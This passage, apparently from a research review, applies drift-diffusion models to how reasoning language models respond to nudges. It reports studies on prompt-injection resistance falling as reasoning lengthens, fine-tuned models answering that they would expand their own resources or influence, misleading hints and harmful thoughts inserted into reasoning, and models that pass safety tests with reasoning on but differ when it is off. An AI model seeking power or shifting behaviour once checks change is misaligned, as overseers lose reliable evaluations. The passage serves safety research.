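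Longer reasoning can also do harm if attackers can read it. When Wu and colleagues judged the reasoning instead of the final reply, one 14-billion-parameter model's resistance to injections fell from about 90% with 100 tokens of reasoning to below 20% with 16,000. They explain that every extra token is another chance to write something unsafe. The risk rises without evidence accumulating, as it does with repeated attempts at a jailbreak.

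### A bias from fine-tuning

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) provides the most detailed measurements of a nudge at several amounts of reasoning. Disposition drift is a change in a model's tendencies, not the drift of an accumulator. Kaplan fine-tuned versions of Qwen3.5-9B on 6,000 medical questions and answers, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. He then asked each version unrelated questions about whether it would take opportunities to expand its own resources or influence, and counted an answer as aligned if the model declined.

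Kaplan let the models reason for up to a fixed number of tokens, then made them answer. Without reasoning, the version trained on advice that was three-quarters harmful gave 21 percentage points fewer aligned answers than the version trained only on correct advice. With up to 256 tokens of reasoning, the gap fell to 5 points. For the version trained entirely on harmful advice, the gap fell from 40 points to 20.

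Kaplan cautions that part of this is a ceiling effect. Reasoning made every version more aligned, including the one trained on correct advice, so there was less room for a difference. Converting the rates to log-odds shows how much of the fading remains:

| | No reasoning | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned answers, correct advice only | 84.4% | 93.9% | 94.7% | 96.7% |
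| Aligned answers, 75% harmful advice | 63.5% | 89.2% | 93.0% | 92.3% |
| Aligned answers, 100% harmful advice | 44.6% | 73.5% | 79.1% | 79.8% |
| Gap in log-odds, 75% harmful | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Gap in log-odds, 100% harmful | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

With entirely harmful training, the gap in log-odds hardly changes. The bias seems to halve in percentage points mainly because the logistic curve is flatter near 100%. With three-quarters harmful training, the log-odds gap does shrink, which explains some of the fading. A constant nudge of 1.1 would have left a gap of about 11 points after 256 tokens, but the actual gap was 5. The rise to 0.9 at 4,096 tokens may be noise, since a difference of two points near 100% is a large change in log-odds.

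These results mostly fit a head start in a drift-diffusion model, which should add a constant or slightly shrinking amount to the log-odds as reasoning gets longer. A single threshold applied to the log-odds fits them equally well. A nudge to the drift doesn't fit, because its contribution should have grown. Without reasoning, the version trained entirely on harmful advice gave aligned answers less than half the time. If training had reversed its drift, more reasoning should have lowered that rate further, but the rate rose to 80%.

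Kaplan suggests that fine-tuning may have changed mainly how the model answers directly, because the training examples contained no reasoning. This explanation doesn't involve accumulation. To test whether deliberation mattered, he replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated sentence. For the version trained on three-quarters harmful data, the gap was 23 points with no reasoning, about 15 with either filler and 5 with the model's own reasoning. Some of the fading may therefore come from having a reasoning phase at all, whatever it contains. But the effect of filler is uncertain, because only one of the four comparisons between filler and no reasoning was statistically significant.

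Another of Kaplan's experiments fits drift diffusion better, though only in hindsight. He put 100 examples of harmful medical advice in the original model's prompt and let it reason. Its self-interest answers did not change, but it ran out of tokens before answering 55 of 790 questions. With 100 examples of correct advice, it answered every question. In drift diffusion, a nudge that weakens the drift without reversing it should also slow decisions, and it may hardly change the choices if the boundaries are far apart.

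A reasoning model could pass a safety test and then behave differently when an operator shortens or disables its reasoning to save money. Kaplan recommends testing with reasoning both on and off.

### Commitment points

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces after each sentence and made the model answer immediately. In most traces, a single sentence produced most of the rise in confidence. The researchers call this sentence the commitment boundary because the answer usually stayed the same after it. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest increase in confidence was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came, on average, after 13% to 23% of the tokens in a Gemma model and 43% to 68% in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the task.

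A sudden jump is hard to explain if evidence arrives in many small pieces. But most of the problems were mathematical or logical, where one line of working can supply the whole answer. The researchers also kept only traces in which reasoning substantially raised the model's confidence, which excludes problems it could already solve without reasoning.

In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a more gradual process when gpt-oss-20b had to move through a grid, collect a key and reach a goal. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a direction. The average probability of the move it eventually made rose from 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning to 92% in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. The median commitment point came 49% of the way through the reasoning.

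This gradual rise is compatible with drift diffusion, but the simplest form of that model does not predict the long remainder, because reaching a boundary should end the decision. The model can still fit if the remainder is treated as part of the response, like the time a person takes to press a button.

The commitment point also depends on how commitment is defined. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the point after which the log-odds of "yes" against "no" keep favouring the final answer until it appears, having first favoured it by at least 2. In simple arithmetic tasks, a small Qwen model met this condition, on average, 17 to 31 tokens before its answer was visible. *Answer-Distribution Trajectories* (Gonzàlez I Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues, 2026) instead has models finish their reasoning many times from each point and records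 the distribution of final answers.

After a nudge, the answer a model gives when forced to stop reasoning early can differ greatly from the one it is likely to reach if allowed to finish.

### Early and late pushes

Zhou and colleagues inserted a misleading hint at 90 points where a small reasoning model already had the correct answer to a maths problem. The hint gave a wrong answer and claimed that the model had made an error. When the researchers made the model answer immediately, it was right 32.2% of the time. When they let it continue reasoning, it was right 93.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% without the hint.

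A drift-diffusion model predicts this pattern. A one-off push moves the accumulated evidence toward the wrong boundary, but the total usually recovers if the drift still favours the right answer and the boundaries are far enough apart. The same push just before a forced answer leaves no time for recovery. A language model could also recover without accumulating evidence, by rereading the problem and recalculating the answer.

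Recovery may therefore depend on having something to check the push against, such as the correct answer to a maths problem. A borderline request may have no correct response, and in Yamaguchi's experiment a single opening sentence could determine whether the model refused. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) also found that larger models were less robust to short irrelevant thoughts inserted into their reasoning. When the inserted thoughts contained a harmful request, the smallest model in each family resisted best.

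If reaching the commitment point were like crossing a boundary, a later push should have no effect. Scalena and colleagues found that changes to the text after that point had less effect than changes before it. When they altered 20% of the numbers in the later text, gpt-oss-20b kept its answer in 95% of traces, compared with 61% when they altered the same share in the earlier text. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because when they altered the earlier text they also removed the later text, where the model might have corrected itself.

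More direct pushes can still change a strong preference. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, then made the model act. The sentence changed the choice every time when the model had given its eventual move a probability below 70%, and 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 95%. A probability of 95% corresponds to log-odds of 2.9, so the sentence must often have shifted the log-odds by about 3 or more. A constant added to the log-odds can explain both the reversals and why confident choices were harder to change, whereas a boundary that makes a decision final can't explain the reversals.

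These were forced choices, so further reasoning might have undone some of the reversals, as it did after Zhou's hint. Together, the two experiments suggest that the time between a push and the answer matters more than whether the push comes before or after the commitment point.

The effect also depends on the kind of nudge. When Okcu and colleagues steered the activations of the last 12 reasoning tokens instead of adding a sentence, they produced the intended change in 3.6% of cases, no more often than with a random vector. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that steering changed the log-odds but did not reliably change the answer.

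### Unrelated text and a lowered boundary

Text that favours neither option can also affect a decision if it changes how long the model reasons. *Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) put long passages of Shakespeare before maths and science problems. All five models in the main experiment reasoned less than when they saw the problem alone, and most became less accurate. Qwen3.5-27B used 43% fewer reasoning tokens on olympiad problems, and its accuracy fell from 74.5% to 67.8%.

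Most of the shortening came after the model had found a possible answer, as it did less double-checking. In Qwen3-32B, the reasoning shrank by 12.4% up to the first candidate answer and by 36.1% after it.

A lowered boundary would explain why reasoning became both shorter and less accurate, but not by itself why the two parts shrank by different amounts. Explaining that requires also assuming that the model must do a certain amount of work to find any answer, and that the boundary applies mainly to its confidence in that answer. This assumption is reasonable, but it was made after seeing the data.

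A better test is to keep the evidence exactly the same and check whether the model stops sooner. Rodionov and colleagues removed the last 64 tokens from nearly finished traces and had the model generate 64 new ones, varying the amount of unrelated text before the problem. They also prompted the model to report its confidence in the shortened traces.

| | No unrelated text | 128 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
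|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning ended within 64 tokens | 21% | 26% | 46% |
| Highest confidence rating, traces written without unrelated text | 62.0% | 68.0% | 90.4% |
| Highest confidence rating, traces written with unrelated text | 41.2% | 48.2% | 85.4% |

The model was more than twice as likely to stop after the same reasoning, as expected if the boundary were lowered. In a race model, raising the baseline would also make stopping more likely, but only lowering the boundary would reduce the accumulator's level at the moment of choice.

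If we treat stated confidence as a rough measure of that level, the results favour a raised baseline. The model was more confident near the end when its context included unrelated text. Judging each trace in its original context, it gave the highest rating to 85.4% of the traces written with unrelated text and 62.0% of those written without it. When it judged both sets without the unrelated text, it gave the highest rating to only 41.2% of the traces written with it. The model seems to have stopped with a weaker case because it overestimated how strong the case was. This does not rule out a lowered boundary, because stated confidence may not determine when a model stops.

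When prompted for maximum effort, gpt-oss-120b wrote about 14% more reasoning both with and without the unrelated text, so the text still cut its reasoning by 51%. Making Gemma 4 31B check its work after it had finished raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 68.3% with the unrelated text in place, and to 71.8% with the text removed. The model also checked for longer without the text, so the larger gain doesn't show that each check was more effective.

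Rodionov and colleagues did not test attacks, but agents often work with long documents in their context. If later checking undoes a misleading hint, unrelated text could make the hint more likely to change the final answer. Repeating Zhou's experiment with and without the Shakespeare text would test this.
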